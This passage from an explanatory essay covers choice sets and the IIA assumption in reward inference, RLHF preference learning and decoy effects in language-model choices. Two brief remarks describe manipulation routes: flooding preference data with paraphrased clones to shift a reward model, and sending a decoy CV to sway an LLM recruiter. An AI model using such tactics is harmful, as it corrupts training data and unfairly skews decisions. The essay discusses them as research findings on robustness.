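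For each class, the researchers drew six random pairs of human and robot choice sets in each of four grids, for 24 cases. The human always demonstrated the best path in their own set. *Regret* is the true reward the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the human's set. It can be negative because a wrong assumption sometimes leads the robot closer to the truth, as in A2 above.

| Class | Mean regret | Standard deviation |
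|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| A2 | −0.04 | 0.49 |
| A3 | −0.001 | 0.60 |
| B2 | 0.23 | 0.64 |
| B3 | 2.06 | 6.38 |

The median regret was 0 in every class, so the wrong set often made no difference to how well the robot did. The high mean in B3 comes from a few cases with large regret. The worst had a regret of 24.7, half of the total for all 24 cases.

Freedman and colleagues explain these disasters with an example in which the human can choose between only two paths, both poor, and demonstrates the one with slightly less lava. The robot's set includes that path and some shorter ones with less lava, but not the path the human rejected. The human's path is the longest in the robot's set and has the most lava, so the robot infers that the human likes long walks and lava. If the set also includes the rejected path, as in B2, the robot correctly infers that the human dislikes lava, but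 it still infers that the human likes long walks.

A rejected option protects the robot only if the chooser rejected something. The peanut shopper is a B2 case, since the robot's set contains everything the shopper considered plus a better pack. But the shopper rejected nothing, so the flashy pack they chose is the worst option in the robot's set, and the robot draws the opposite conclusion, as it does in B3.

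Another test used a more realistic bias. To a person, "goal" can mean the place where a path ends, so the simulated human considered only paths that ended there. The robot also considered a path that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. The human had to demonstrate a long path through lava, and the robot took this as a rejection of the lava-free path. Regret was 0.67 in this single constructed example, where the robot wrongly included one option.

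### When errors cancel out

Freedman and colleagues also prove that the expected regret is zero under two conditions. The first is that the human would make the same choice from either set. The second is that every pair of sets is equally likely to occur with the human's and robot's sets swapped. Swapping the sets then reverses the sign of the regret, so gains and losses cancel. The A1 and A2 rows of the peanut table show such a swap, in which 94 and 73 per cent trade places.

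Both conditions are hard to meet. The first excludes B2 and B3, where the human would have chosen a different option from the robot's set. The second requires robots to overlook options as often as people do, and in the same way. A designer who lists every product in a shop will nearly always list more than a shopper notices, so the errors run in one direction and there is no reason to expect them to cancel. Even where the theorem applies, it describes an average over many cases and guarantees nothing about any particular shopper.

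### Should a robot assume a large set or a small one?

Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a large assumed set because regret was slightly negative in A2 and highest in B3. The evidence for a benefit in A2 is very weak. With 24 cases and a standard deviation of 0.49, chance alone could easily move the mean by 0.1, more than the measured benefit of 0.04. The case for avoiding B3 is stronger, but it depends heavily on a few extreme results. The researchers also note that random choice sets are unrealistic. A shopper is more likely to overlook a plain pack than a flashy one.

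The comparison also leaves out cases where enlarging the robot's set changes the letter of the class as well as the number. The robot would have made no mistake about the peanut shopper if it had assumed that the shopper considered only the flashy pack, so adding the plain pack to its set created the error. Adding options also created the error about the path that ended short of the goal. A large set may also contain many near-duplicates, which distort the logit rule in a different way.

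Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, give the opposite advice. In their example, someone wants a robot arm to carry coffee upright but can't control the joystick well enough and spills most of the cup. If the robot assumes the person could have shown it any movement, it will infer that they wanted to spill coffee. If it instead compares the movement only with others at least as clumsy, it will find that the person spilled less than they might have.

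Jonnavittula and Losey prove that when a robot learns from a person who always picks the best available option, it can become certain of the wrong reward if it assumes the person had options they didn't have. If it instead leaves out some of the options they did have, at worst it learns nothing. The person's choice is still the best in any smaller set that contains it, so the robot never rules out the true reward.

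They also prove that a robot becomes overconfident when its set of options is too large. In the gridworlds, however, robots tended to be underconfident in A2, where their sets were too large, and overconfident in A1, where they were too small. Both results can be right because the proof assumes that the chooser never makes mistakes. If the robot allows for mistakes, adding options can raise or lower its confidence. In the peanut table, the robot's confidence rises from 73 to 94 per cent in A2 and falls from 88 to 69 per cent in B2.

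Waiting for people to demonstrate everything they could do takes too long. If someone can either tilt a cup or flip it over, and strongly prefers tilting (by 5 units of utility), there is at most a 29 per cent chance that they flip it even once in 50 demonstrations. Jonnavittula and Losey therefore generate alternatives by making each demonstration noisier, or by altering it to use fewer or steadier joystick movements.

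They tested this with ten students who used a joystick to teach an arm three tasks, including the coffee task. The method estimated the reward more accurately than one that allowed every movement, and the students preferred it. But the researchers had made it impossible for the students to do the tasks properly, which suits a method that assumes people are doing their best with limited control. The study did not include skilled users who tilt the cup on purpose, and the method might wrongly infer that such users were trying to keep it upright.

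The size of the set therefore matters less than which options it contains. An option the person considered and rejected is useful evidence, but one they never considered can mislead the robot, no matter how many other options the set includes.

### Inferring attention and preference together

Economists have tried to infer from choices alone which options a person noticed. This is impossible without further assumptions. Cheung, Lin and Sheu (2026) point out in *Revealed Attentional Interference* that any pattern of choices fits any preferences if people might notice only the option they choose. This is much like Armstrong and Mindermann's result about planners, with inattention in place of bias.

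Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, show that some preferences can be inferred if we assume that removing an option someone hasn't noticed does not change which other options they notice. Suppose a shopper takes cashews from a shelf of cashews, peanuts and walnuts, but takes walnuts once the peanuts have sold out. Removing the peanuts changed the choice, so the shopper must have noticed them. The shopper still took cashews when peanuts were available, and so must prefer cashews to peanuts.

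The observer still can't rank cashews against walnuts. The shopper may prefer walnuts but have overlooked them while the peanuts were on the shelf, or prefer cashews but have overlooked them after the peanuts were gone.

The method can correct the more cautious approach of Bernheim and Rangel, who rank A above B if the person never chooses B when A is available. In an example adapted from Masatlioglu and colleagues, a shopper likes walnuts best, then cashews, almonds and peanuts, but only visits the first aisle. Each aisle holds two products. The shop puts peanuts and almonds in the first aisle whenever it has them, and cashews cannot share an aisle with peanuts because both come in large boxes. The shopper therefore never buys cashews when peanuts are in stock, and buys peanuts when the shop has only those two, so Bernheim and Rangel's criterion wrongly ranks peanuts above cashews.

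With all four products in stock, the shopper buys almonds. If the peanuts sell out, cashews move into the first aisle and the shopper buys them, which reveals a preference for almonds over peanuts. If the almonds then sell out too, the shopper switches to walnuts, which reveals a preference for cashews over almonds. The observer can therefore conclude that the shopper prefers cashews to peanuts. Bernheim and Rangel allow an analyst to take account of a chooser's mistaken belief about what is on offer, but only if the analyst knows about it.

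The method reveals very little in decoy cases. If a student picks the bundle from the longer *Economist* menu and the web edition from the shorter one, the observer learns that the student noticed the print-only subscription and prefers the bundle to it, which is obvious from the prices. The student's preference between the bundle and the web edition remains unknown.

The method also doesn't help with the peanut shopper, who would buy the flashy pack whether or not the plain one was on the shelf. Choices that never conflict are equally consistent with noticing every option and with noticing only the chosen one. If people always noticed at least two options, their choices from pairs would reveal their whole ranking, but the peanut shopper notices only the flashy pack. The method's basic assumption can also fail, for example if an unnoticed product clutters the shelf and hides another.

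A robot in the shop can test this more easily by pointing to the plain pack and seeing whether the shopper switches. Freedman and colleagues similarly suggest that robots could check their assumed choice sets with the person.

### Estimating with an unknown consideration set

Cheung and colleagues study displays and advertisements, which can bring a product to a shopper's attention and push others out of it. They assume that the analyst knows how often each product was on display, and ask how often the displays can have caught shoppers' attention. Suppose a shop displays a pack on 80 per cent of visits, and shoppers would buy it whenever they considered it. If they buy it on only 20 per cent of visits, the display caught their attention on at most a quarter of the visits when it was up. To find a minimum for this share as well, Cheung and colleagues assume that, without displays, removing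 products never makes shoppers less likely to consider any given set of those that remain. Some violations of regularity must then be due to the displays.

Price changes may also reveal which options people considered. In *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?*, Abaluck and Adams (2017) start from models in which shoppers consider every option. In these models, a change in one hotel's price affects demand for a second hotel as much as a change in the second hotel's price affects demand for the first. This symmetry breaks down if a price change also affects which hotels people consider. In a laboratory experiment, Abaluck and Adams used such asymmetries to recover both preferences and the probability of considering each item from final choices alone.

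Bhattacharya and Martin (2026), in *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare*, show that the test doesn't always work. Shoppers who consider every product can still respond asymmetrically if the value of an extra dollar depends on what they buy. Responses can also be symmetric when shoppers consider only some products, as long as prices don't affect which ones they consider.

Bhattacharya and Martin also show that some questions can be answered without separating attention from taste. Suppose the flashy peanuts go up by 50 cents. A shopper who keeps buying them is 50 cents worse off, whether she never noticed the plain pack or noticed it but would never eat what is in it. In general, an analyst can treat an overlooked product as one the shopper noticed and ranked last. This changes neither the predicted purchases nor the compensation that a price rise would call for, provided the price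 rise doesn't change what people consider. An economist assessing a tax can therefore often ignore the distinction, but it matters for a robot that does the shopping, because the plain pack may be worth buying for a shopper who overlooked it but not for one who would never eat it.

Guevara (2026), in *Consistent estimation in logit models using historical choices as practical consideration set*, builds the consideration set from a person's past choices. People must have considered anything they chose, and IIA allows the analyst to leave out the other options. Guevara proves that the estimates approach the true values as the numbers of people and past choices grow, if people follow the logit rule and neither their tastes nor the options change. In simulations, about five past choices per person seemed to be enough, but the method failed when the attributes of the options varied between occasions.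 If someone has only ever bought flashy peanuts, the set has one member and the analyst learns nothing from the purchases. Drawing no conclusion is safe, but it discards the evidence from a shopper who saw both packs every time and preferred the flashy one.

### Differences that people fail to notice

People who compare two answers from a language model see both, but may still miss the difference that matters. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the answers are about equally good from those that are hard because the better answer's advantage is difficult to spot. Both kinds produce votes close to 50–50, so under the Bradley-Terry model both imply a small difference in reward.

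A third answer can then reverse the ranking of the other two. In an example of Xing's, A is the best of three answers, B is second and C is worst. B is easily seen to be better than C, but A's advantages are subtle. Suppose A wins 60 per cent of its comparisons with each of the others, while B beats C 88 per cent of the time. The majority picks the better answer in every pair. But if each pair gets equally many votes, the Bradley-Terry scores that best fit all three results are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. The model would rank A above B if it were fitted only to their direct comparisons, but including C makes it rank B first.

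More votes would not help, because the model already fits the exact percentages. Xing found a possible sign of the problem in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. The votes contained larger cyclic patterns than chance would explain, and no single set of scores can reproduce such patterns. Uneven attention would produce them, but so would voters with different tastes, as in the three-candidate election. An observer needs more than the votes to separate reward from attention. Xing uses data from a perceptual task to illustrate how response times and eye movements could help.

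## Training a reward model on four answers instead of two

People with different tastes can mislead an observer even if each of them notices every option and chooses well. This matters for chatbots because their developers infer what people want from the pooled choices of many *annotators*. A developer has a language model write two answers to each of many prompts, and asks an annotator which answer is better. The developer then trains a reward model, a network that scores each answer. Training adjusts the network to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible under the logit rule, with the scores as utilities. Finally, the developer tunes the language model to write answers that score highly, while keeping it close to the original, or *base*, model. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

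The logit rule applies to sets of any size, so a developer could show annotators four answers at a time instead of two. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) shows that this change can make the reward model learn the opposite of what most people want.

### How the more popular answer loses

Suppose a language model writes two types of political commentary. Type 1 appeals to 60 per cent of people and type 2 to the other 40 per cent, and nobody cares which answer of their preferred type they get. Annotators see two type-1 answers and one type-2 answer. Those who like type 1 split evenly between its two answers, so the shares are 30, 30 and 40 per cent. The logit rule then gives

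r(type 2) − r(type 1) = ln(0.4/0.3) = ln(4/3) ≈ 0.29,

and the reward model favours the less popular type. If annotators see one answer of each type, the shares are 60 and 40 per cent, and the model correctly puts type 1 ahead by ln(3/2), or 0.41.

The arithmetic resembles that of the red-bus problem, but the commuter there was indifferent between car and bus, while everyone here clearly prefers one type. Each person's own choices satisfy IIA. Someone who likes type 1 never picks type 2, and is equally likely to pick either type-1 answer whatever else is on offer. IIA fails only when the developer pools everyone's choices, because the odds of a given type-1 answer over the type-2 answer are then 3 to 2 in the pair and 3 to 4 in the triple. Nobody was misled by a decoy, overlooked an answer or made a mistake. An observer who knew which group each choice came from could fit separate rewards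 for the two groups without conflict.

A rule that recognises duplicates would also get the order right. Under LESS, the rule for robot paths, the two type-1 answers would split the weight of a single answer, so the same shares of 30, 30 and 40 per cent would put type 1 ahead by ln(3/2).

### How large a majority has to be

In practice the base model writes the answers, so the mix varies from set to set. Let q be the proportion of type-1 answers that the base model writes, k the number of answers in each set, and p the proportion of people who like type 1. Xu and colleagues prove that, for sets of three or more and with enough data, RLHF produces a model that writes almost only type 2 if p is below

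F = (q − q^k) / (1 − q^k − (1 − q)^k).

F is the average proportion of type-1 answers in the sets that contain both types. Only these sets show which type people prefer. If both types had the same score, the logit rule would predict that people pick a type-1 answer in a fraction F of these sets. If they pick type 1 less often than F, training has to give it a lower score than type 2.

The table shows the support that type 1 needs in order to come out ahead.

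| Answers per set | Base model writes 80% type 1 | 50% type 1 | 20% type 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 60% | 50% | 40% |
| 4 | 66% | 50% | 34% |
| 8 | 76% | 50% | 24% |

If 80 per cent of the base model's answers are type 1 and 60 per cent of people prefer type 1, then type 1 wins with pairs, ties with triples and loses with sets of four. The last column shows the reverse error, where an answer that only 40 per cent of people like can win because the base model seldom writes it. With more than two answers per set, the method therefore penalises answers the base model writes often, including popular answers it has already learned to give.

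Tuning then magnifies the error, since even a small difference in scores can greatly change what the language model writes. In simulations with 60 per cent support and an 80 per cent base model, training on enough pairs produced models that consistently wrote type 1, while training on larger sets produced models that consistently wrote type 2. *Direct preference optimisation*, or DPO, which tunes the language model on the choices without a separate reward model, gave the same result.

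### Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?

Xu and colleagues then tested whether a real network makes this error. Their only prompt asked whether Oppenheimer had won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 tended to answer in one short sentence, while GPT-4 added some background. They used two training sets of 800 queries each. Each query had one answer from each model in the first set, and one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4 in the second.

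GPT-4 also served as the annotators. The researchers told it to prefer informative answers in 70 per cent of cases and concise ones in the rest. It chose an answer by GPT-4 about 70 per cent of the time, whether it was given two answers or four. With four, each of the three GPT-4 answers therefore got about 23 per cent of the choices, and the GPT-3.5 answer got 30 per cent. The logit rule should then score the GPT-3.5 answer higher than each GPT-4 answer by ln(30/23.3), or about 0.25.

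The researchers tested the reward models on 1,000 new pairs. The model trained on pairs gave the chosen answer the higher score about 70 per cent of the time. This is about the best any fixed ranking of the two styles could do, because 30 per cent of the choices go the other way. The model trained on sets of four did so less than 50 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing, and tended to rate GPT-3.5's answers higher.

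The researchers chose both the split of tastes and the three-to-one mix of answers, and no humans took part. The experiment therefore shows that training a real network reproduces the predicted error, but it doesn't show how often developers' data would cause it. Sets of more than two answers do occur in practice. Xu and colleagues mention software that suggests several replies to a customer-service agent, who sends one or writes another, and those choices can serve as training data.

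### Methods that fail even with pairs

Some methods go wrong with only two answers per set. *Inclusive learning* is meant to produce a language model that reflects the range of people's tastes, so the model should write type 1 in 60 per cent of cases. The method uses the probability that the model writes an answer as that answer's weight in the logit rule. Trained on choices between one answer of each type, the model learns to make each type-1 answer 1.5 times as probable as each type-2 answer. With ten possible answers of each type, it writes type 1 with probability 15/25, or 60 per cent, as intended. But with ten type-1 answers and a hundred type-2 answers, that probability falls to 15/115, or 13 per cent.

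An idea that takes a thousand words to explain can be phrased in far more ways than one that takes ten. Xu and colleagues therefore expect inclusive learning to favour long answers even when most people prefer the short idea. They prove that another method, sequence likelihood calibration, has the same flaw.

### Near-duplicates in data made of pairs

Standard RLHF with pairs avoids both of these errors, but a near-duplicate can still change what the reward model learns. When annotators disagree, the model ranks answers by their average win rate against all the others, provided that every pair of answers is compared equally often and each answer has its own score. This is essentially a voting rule called the Borda count. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) builds on this earlier finding, and *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that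 DPO follows the same rule.

An answer's average win rate depends on which answers it is compared with. In Procaccia and colleagues' counterexample, 40 per cent of people rank three answers a, b, c, 30 per cent rank them c, a, b, and 30 per cent rank them b, c, a. Each person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, with utilities of ln 100, ln 10 and 0 for their first-, second- and third-ranked answers. The table shows how often each answer wins, counting a comparison with itself as half a win.

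| Answer | Against a | Against b | Against c | Total | Total with a copy of c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 1.59 | 2.04 |
| b | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| c | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 1.41 | 1.91 |

Answer a initially ranks first. Adding an exact copy of c introduces another opponent that b usually beats and a usually loses to, so b moves into first place even though nobody's opinion of a or b has changed. This again happens because the model pools people with different utilities. If everyone had the same utilities, one set of scores would fit every pair, and adding a copy of c would not change the ranking.

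Someone who wanted b to win could exploit this by submitting paraphrases of c. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns more generally that contributors who understand the rule could influence the result through the comparisons they provide.

Procaccia and colleagues call a method *robust to approximate clones* if, for any tolerance, however small, a new answer that is close enough to an existing one gets nearly the same reward and changes no existing reward by more than the tolerance. This has to hold only when the win rates in the data match those in the population, because with less data even a copy can provide new information. Standard reward learning does not meet this definition, because the counterexample uses an exact copy, which is at a distance of zero.

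Their repair gives each answer a weight equal to the share of all possible answers that lie closer to it than to any other answer in the data. Each comparison counts in proportion to the product of its two answers' weights. Three answers at three corners of a square, for example, have weights of 37.5, 25 and 37.5 per cent. If a fourth answer appears close to the third, the first two weights change only to 34 and 24 per cent, and the two close answers split the remaining 42 per cent into 39.5 and 2.5. The uneven split hardly matters because people judge those two answers almost alike. In the counterexample, if c and its copy share c's original weight of a third, the weighted win rates of a and b return to 53 and 50 per cent, and a is first again.

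Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted method is robust to approximate clones, as long as each person's rewards for similar answers are similar. They also tested the method on descriptions of Paris that GPT-4o mini wrote, each focused on food, art or romance. The model then simulated three groups of annotators whose tastes formed the same cycle as in the counterexample. A second dataset added descriptions focused on restaurants, which are similar to those about food. Each dataset had 1,000 comparisons. Adding the restaurant descriptions moved the top score from romance to art under the standard method, but the average scores for the three original topics stayed roughly the same under the weighted method.

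The researchers built this population to make clones matter, and say that the test does not show how common the problem is. Their proof also assumes that every pair is compared many times, whereas in practice each answer may appear in only one comparison. They suggest grouping similar answers first and then comparing the groups.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that someone still has to specify when two options are close, as with robot paths. Procaccia and colleagues measured closeness using an *embedding*, a list of numbers that another network computes from the text. If an embedding places an answer next to its negation, the method will treat the two as near-duplicates even though people judge them very differently.

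### Does RLHF assume IIA or violate it?

Xu and colleagues write that RLHF assumes IIA, by which they mean the condition on choice probabilities. In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) write that RLHF violates IIA, but they mean the condition on the group's ranking, so both claims are right.

In an example from the second paper, two people rank three colours in the order red, green, blue, and three people rank them blue, red, green. If the data contain only red and blue, blue wins by three votes to two, and the reward model scores it higher by ln(3/2), or about 0.41. Adding green changes nobody's preference between red and blue. Red beats green five to nothing, while blue beats it only three to two, so red now has 7 wins and blue has 6. The best-fitting scores put red ahead by about 0.31.

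The reward model violates the second condition partly because it assumes the first. It gives each colour a single score, and no three scores can reproduce all three results. Red always beat green, but raising red's score to fit that result also raises it relative to blue's.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained copies of a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, on 2,048 simulated comparisons from this population. The RLHF model almost always answered blue with two colours and red with three.

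They propose replacing the single winner with a *maximal lottery*, a probability distribution over answers that no other distribution beats. One distribution beats another if, when an answer is drawn at random from each, a larger share of people on average prefer the first answer to the second than the reverse. If one answer would win a majority vote against every other, the lottery always picks it. A language model can learn to approximate the lottery by training against its own answers. In the experiment, a model trained this way almost always answered blue, whether or not green was included. For a population whose preferences formed a symmetrical cycle, it gave each colour about a third of the time, while the RLHF model settled on green.

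In Procaccia and colleagues' counterexample, the maximal lottery picks a about 42 per cent of the time, b 15 per cent and c 42 per cent. An exact copy of c would split c's 42 per cent with it and leave a and b unchanged. But Halpern and colleagues note that even an extremely close but inexact copy can change the lottery. If slightly more than half of people preferred such a copy to c, and it did as well as c against a and b, it would take c's whole 42 per cent.

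Maximal lotteries satisfy a probabilistic version of IIA, but a third answer can still change the probabilities of the other two. Answer c beats a by 55 to 45, so removing b lowers a's probability from 42 per cent to zero. The experiment tested IIA only on a population in which one colour beat both of the others.

Real reward models are also less flexible than these examples assume, because they calculate every score from the same parameters. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that other comparisons can therefore override even a unanimous preference. If the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, the weights that best fit all the comparisons may score B above A even though everyone prefers A.

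### What a third answer can reveal

According to Halpern and colleagues, developers who ask annotators to rank several answers often convert each ranking into pairs. The conversion corrects the error in the first example. People who like type 1 rank both of its answers above the type-2 answer, so each type-1 answer beats the type-2 answer by 60 to 40.

Xu and colleagues suggest that developers could also convert a single pick into pairs, though they warn that this may have other flaws. In their example it would not help. If the pick counts as beating each rejected answer, the type-2 answer beats each type-1 answer 40 to 30, and the fitted difference is still ln(4/3). Unlike a full ranking, a single pick does not show that people who picked one type-1 answer also preferred the other to type 2.

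Many developers also replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before training. Halpern and colleagues explain that the reward model then ranks answers by how many other answers they beat by majority vote. This puts blue first in the colour example, but it does not protect against clones. In the cycle of a, b and c, each answer beats one other, and adding a copy of c gives b a second win.

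Choices from larger sets also provide information that choices between pairs don't. Xu and colleagues' version of the red-bus problem has three guesses at someone's favourite pet: "dog", "cat" and "feline". If half of people prefer dogs, every pair splits 50–50, as it would if the words named three equally popular animals. The duplicates become apparent only when people choose from all three, because "dog" still gets half the choices instead of a third.

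*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this. It replaces the logit rule with a probit model, which lets people's tastes for similar answers be correlated. For any such model with three or more answers, infinitely many others predict the same choices from every pair. Choices of the best of three determine the model completely, apart from the arbitrary zero and scale of utility. The developer needs data on only some of the possible triples, and the number needed grows roughly with the square of the number of answers instead of the cube. In tests on several real datasets, the method also improved predictions of individual preferences. It can use what someone has already chosen to predict what else they will like, which a single set of logit scores cannot do.

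Whether sets of three help or harm therefore depends on the model the developer fits to them. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes rankings of three or more answers as necessary for identifying hidden groups of annotators. But this applies only when the developer cannot link several choices to the same person. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough. For example, if a population splits evenly between two answers, everyone may be indifferent, or half may strongly prefer one answer and half the other. Asking each person the same question twice would separate these cases, because indifferent people would contradict themselves half the time.

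No method can reliably recover even the average reward from one anonymous comparison per person. Procaccia and colleagues prove this with pairs of populations like these. In the first, everyone values b above a by ln 2, or about 0.69. In the second, half of people value b above a by 4.61, and the other half value a above b by 0.65. The probability that a random person picks a is one third in both populations, but the average advantage of b is 0.69 in the first and 1.98 in the second. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proposes also recording how long each choice takes. In the standard psychological model of such decisions, people choose faster when their preference is stronger, so the half of the second population who strongly prefer b should usually answer sooner than the rest.

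## Third options when the chooser is a language model

Researchers now also infer what language models value by offering them choices and fitting utilities to the answers. When a model has to answer with a single letter, it computes a score for each letter, called a *logit*, and as its last step applies the logit rule to these scores. Buchanan and Foster (2026) show in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that this is exactly McFadden's model, with the scores as utilities.

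IIA does not follow, however. It holds only if the difference between A's and B's scores stays the same when C is added to the menu. The model computes every score from the whole prompt, including C, so adding C can change that difference, and only experiments can show by how much.

### Early tests with decoys

*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) adapted the classic decoy experiment to frying pans, phones, cars and houses, each with a price and a quality rating. Some prompts offered two options, and others added a decoy for one of them, the target. The table shows the target's share of choices with the decoy minus its share without it. "Tuned" models had extra training to follow instructions, in some cases with human feedback. GPT-4 saw an unrelated example question first.

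| Model | Tuned? | Target is the dearer option | Target is the cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|
| DaVinci (GPT-3) | No | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| DaVinci-002 | Yes | −0.13 | −0.08 |
| DaVinci-003 | Yes | −0.02 | 0.08 |
| T5 | No | 0.02 | −0.15 |
| Flan-T5 | Yes | −0.18 | 0.20 |
| Mistral | No | 0.03 | −0.05 |
| Mistral-Instruct | Yes | 0.24 | −0.03 |
| GPT-4 | Yes | 0.38 | 0.05 |

Itzhak and colleagues conclude that tuning introduces or amplifies human-like biases. The evidence on decoys is mixed. GPT-4's score of 38 points is about four times the average gain among Huber and colleagues' students, but most of the other tuned models have negative scores.

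Some of the negative scores have little to do with decoys. DaVinci nearly always chose the last option on the list. Because the researchers used every possible order, a model that always picks the last option chooses the target half of the time from two options and a third of the time from three, which gives a score of −0.17 regardless of the decoy. Part of the apparent effect of tuning on the GPT-3 models may therefore be the loss of this position bias. Flan-T5 almost always chose the more expensive option even without a decoy, which left little room for an increase, and it sometimes switched to a decoy that was even more expensive.

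In *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, Valkanova and Yordanov (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to act as recruiters for six jobs. Each job required two qualifications, which the prompt described as equally important. For a nursing job, for example, one candidate had three years of experience in clinical decision-making and six in patient care, and another had six and three. The decoy had two and five, which was worse than the first candidate on both qualifications but better than the second on patient care, so the first candidate was its target. They averaged the results over all six orders of the candidates.

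Adding the decoy raised the target's share for all six jobs with GPT-3.5 and for five with GPT-4, which violates regularity. The average effect was larger with GPT-4. For the sixth job, mechanical engineer, GPT-4 showed an effect once the decoy had the same degree as the target. An observer who saw GPT-4 choose only from sets of three nurses would conclude that it valued patient care more than clinical decision-making, or the opposite if the decoy resembled the other nurse. GPT-4 also showed a compromise effect.

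With GPT-3.5, a decoy helped the target only if both had the same gender. Unavailable distractors, candidates who were better than the target but had no work permit, also tended to raise the target's share, though less consistently. Valkanova and Yordanov point out that applicants could exploit a language model recruiter with this bias by sending a second, slightly worse CV under another name.

The researchers then added a warning that explained the decoy effect, gave an example and recommended ways to avoid it. The average effect did not change significantly in either model, but with only six jobs, the test could detect only a large change. In GPT-4, the warning reduced or even reversed the effect for house cleaners and social psychologists but slightly increased it for some other jobs, which the average does not show. Because the prompt asked for a single letter, the study does not show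 whether the warning would have been more useful if the models had reasoned before answering.

### Digital twins of survey respondents

A *digital twin* is a language model that tries to answer as a particular person would. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, created twins by giving GPT-4.1 each person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. To test third options, they had 501 people and their twins choose among printers, televisions and phone plans invented for the study. Each made one choice from two options, one from a set with a decoy, and one from a set designed to produce a compromise effect.

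The people showed the attraction effect and the twins did not. The compromise set had no significant effect on people overall, but it did have one on those who took longer to choose. The compromise set also made the twins less likely to choose the target. Peng and colleagues count these results as signs of "hyper-rationality", by which they mean that the twins reason better than the people they imitate.

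The results have simpler explanations. Across all the trials, a twin's odds of choosing the target were roughly 17 times a person's, so a decoy could hardly raise them further. In the compromise set, the third option was a reasonable choice and could take some of the target's share without violating IIA, so the drop does not show a context effect. The results do show that the twins would give misleading predictions of how a decoy affects people.

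Another part of the study, which had no third option, changed the default answer. The default strongly influenced the twins in a well-known question about organ donation but had no detectable effect on them in a new one about green energy. The people showed the reverse pattern. Peng and colleagues suspect that the twins reproduce famous results from their training data. The same may have happened in the earlier decoy tests, which closely followed a famous design.

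### Adding a portfolio that nobody should want

Buchanan and Foster tested more directly whether a third option biases the inference of a model's preferences. In June 2026, they asked 12 models to choose between two investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and standard deviation, a measure of risk. They then added a third portfolio with a lower expected return and higher risk than either of the others. They also swapped the portfolios' positions to correct for any preference for a place in the list. The models had to answer immediately with a single letter.

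For each pair, the researchers measured how much the third portfolio changed the log odds between the original two, and converted the change into an index:

index = 2 / (1 + exp(|change in log odds|)).

The index is 1 if IIA holds. The models' averages ranged from 0.12 to 0.92. In Huber and colleagues' experiment, the average decoy moved the log odds by 0.37, which would give a score of 0.82. Ten of the 12 models scored lower than that. Yet the models were consistent in other ways, as they always favoured a portfolio that was better in both respects and their pairwise choices rarely formed cycles.

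Both findings can be true because the models' preferences were often very strong. Buchanan and Foster estimate that each extra percentage point of expected return raises Gemma 4's log odds of choosing a portfolio by 1.48. A five-point advantage therefore adds 7.4, and the third portfolio's typical shift of 2.7 cannot reverse it. The order of the two portfolios changes only when the model is close to indifferent between them.

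Comparing models by the index can also be misleading. The same change in log odds is equivalent to a larger change in return for a model that responds weakly to returns, because choices reveal only the product of β and utility. The last column below divides each shift by the model's response to a percentage point of return. The conversion is rough because it treats a model's average index as if it came from a single comparison.

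| Model | Index | Change in log odds | Response to one point of return | Change in points of return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.122 | 2.7 | 1.482 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.301 | 1.7 | 0.381 | 4.5 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.503 | 1.1 | 0.284 | 3.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.802 | 0.4 | 1.044 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.920 | 0.2 | 0.039 | 4.1 |

Llama has the best index of the 12 models and Gemma 4 has the worst, but the third portfolio distorts the apparent valuation of the other two portfolios more for Llama than for Gemma 4.

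It is unclear why the odds move. Buchanan and Foster suggest that the cause is the same sensitivity to position that makes models favour one of two identical portfolios, but across their 12 models the scores for the two problems have a correlation of only about 0.24. An ordinary decoy effect is also unlikely to be the cause, because the third portfolio was worse than both of the others and so favoured neither. In the hiring study, candidates who were worse than both of the others had little influence.

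The prompt may be partly responsible, since it begins by stating how many options there are. A better test would swap the third option for a different one, keeping the total at three. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) uses this design for models that judge answers to a prompt. It shows a judge the answers A, B and C, then A, B and D, and checks whether the ranking of A and B reverses.

Survey questions have a similar problem. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) gives an example in which a model answers how important family is in life. With "not at all important" on the list, it gives "very important" 84 per cent and "not very important" 7 per cent. When "not at all important" is removed, the figures are 75 and 15 per cent, although the model had given that answer almost no weight. The odds of "very important" over "not very important" fall from 12:1 to 5:1. This may not be a mistake, because "not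 very important" is now the lowest point on the scale. It could therefore mean something stronger and, like the last apple on the tray, arguably no longer be the same option.

### Near-duplicates and long lists

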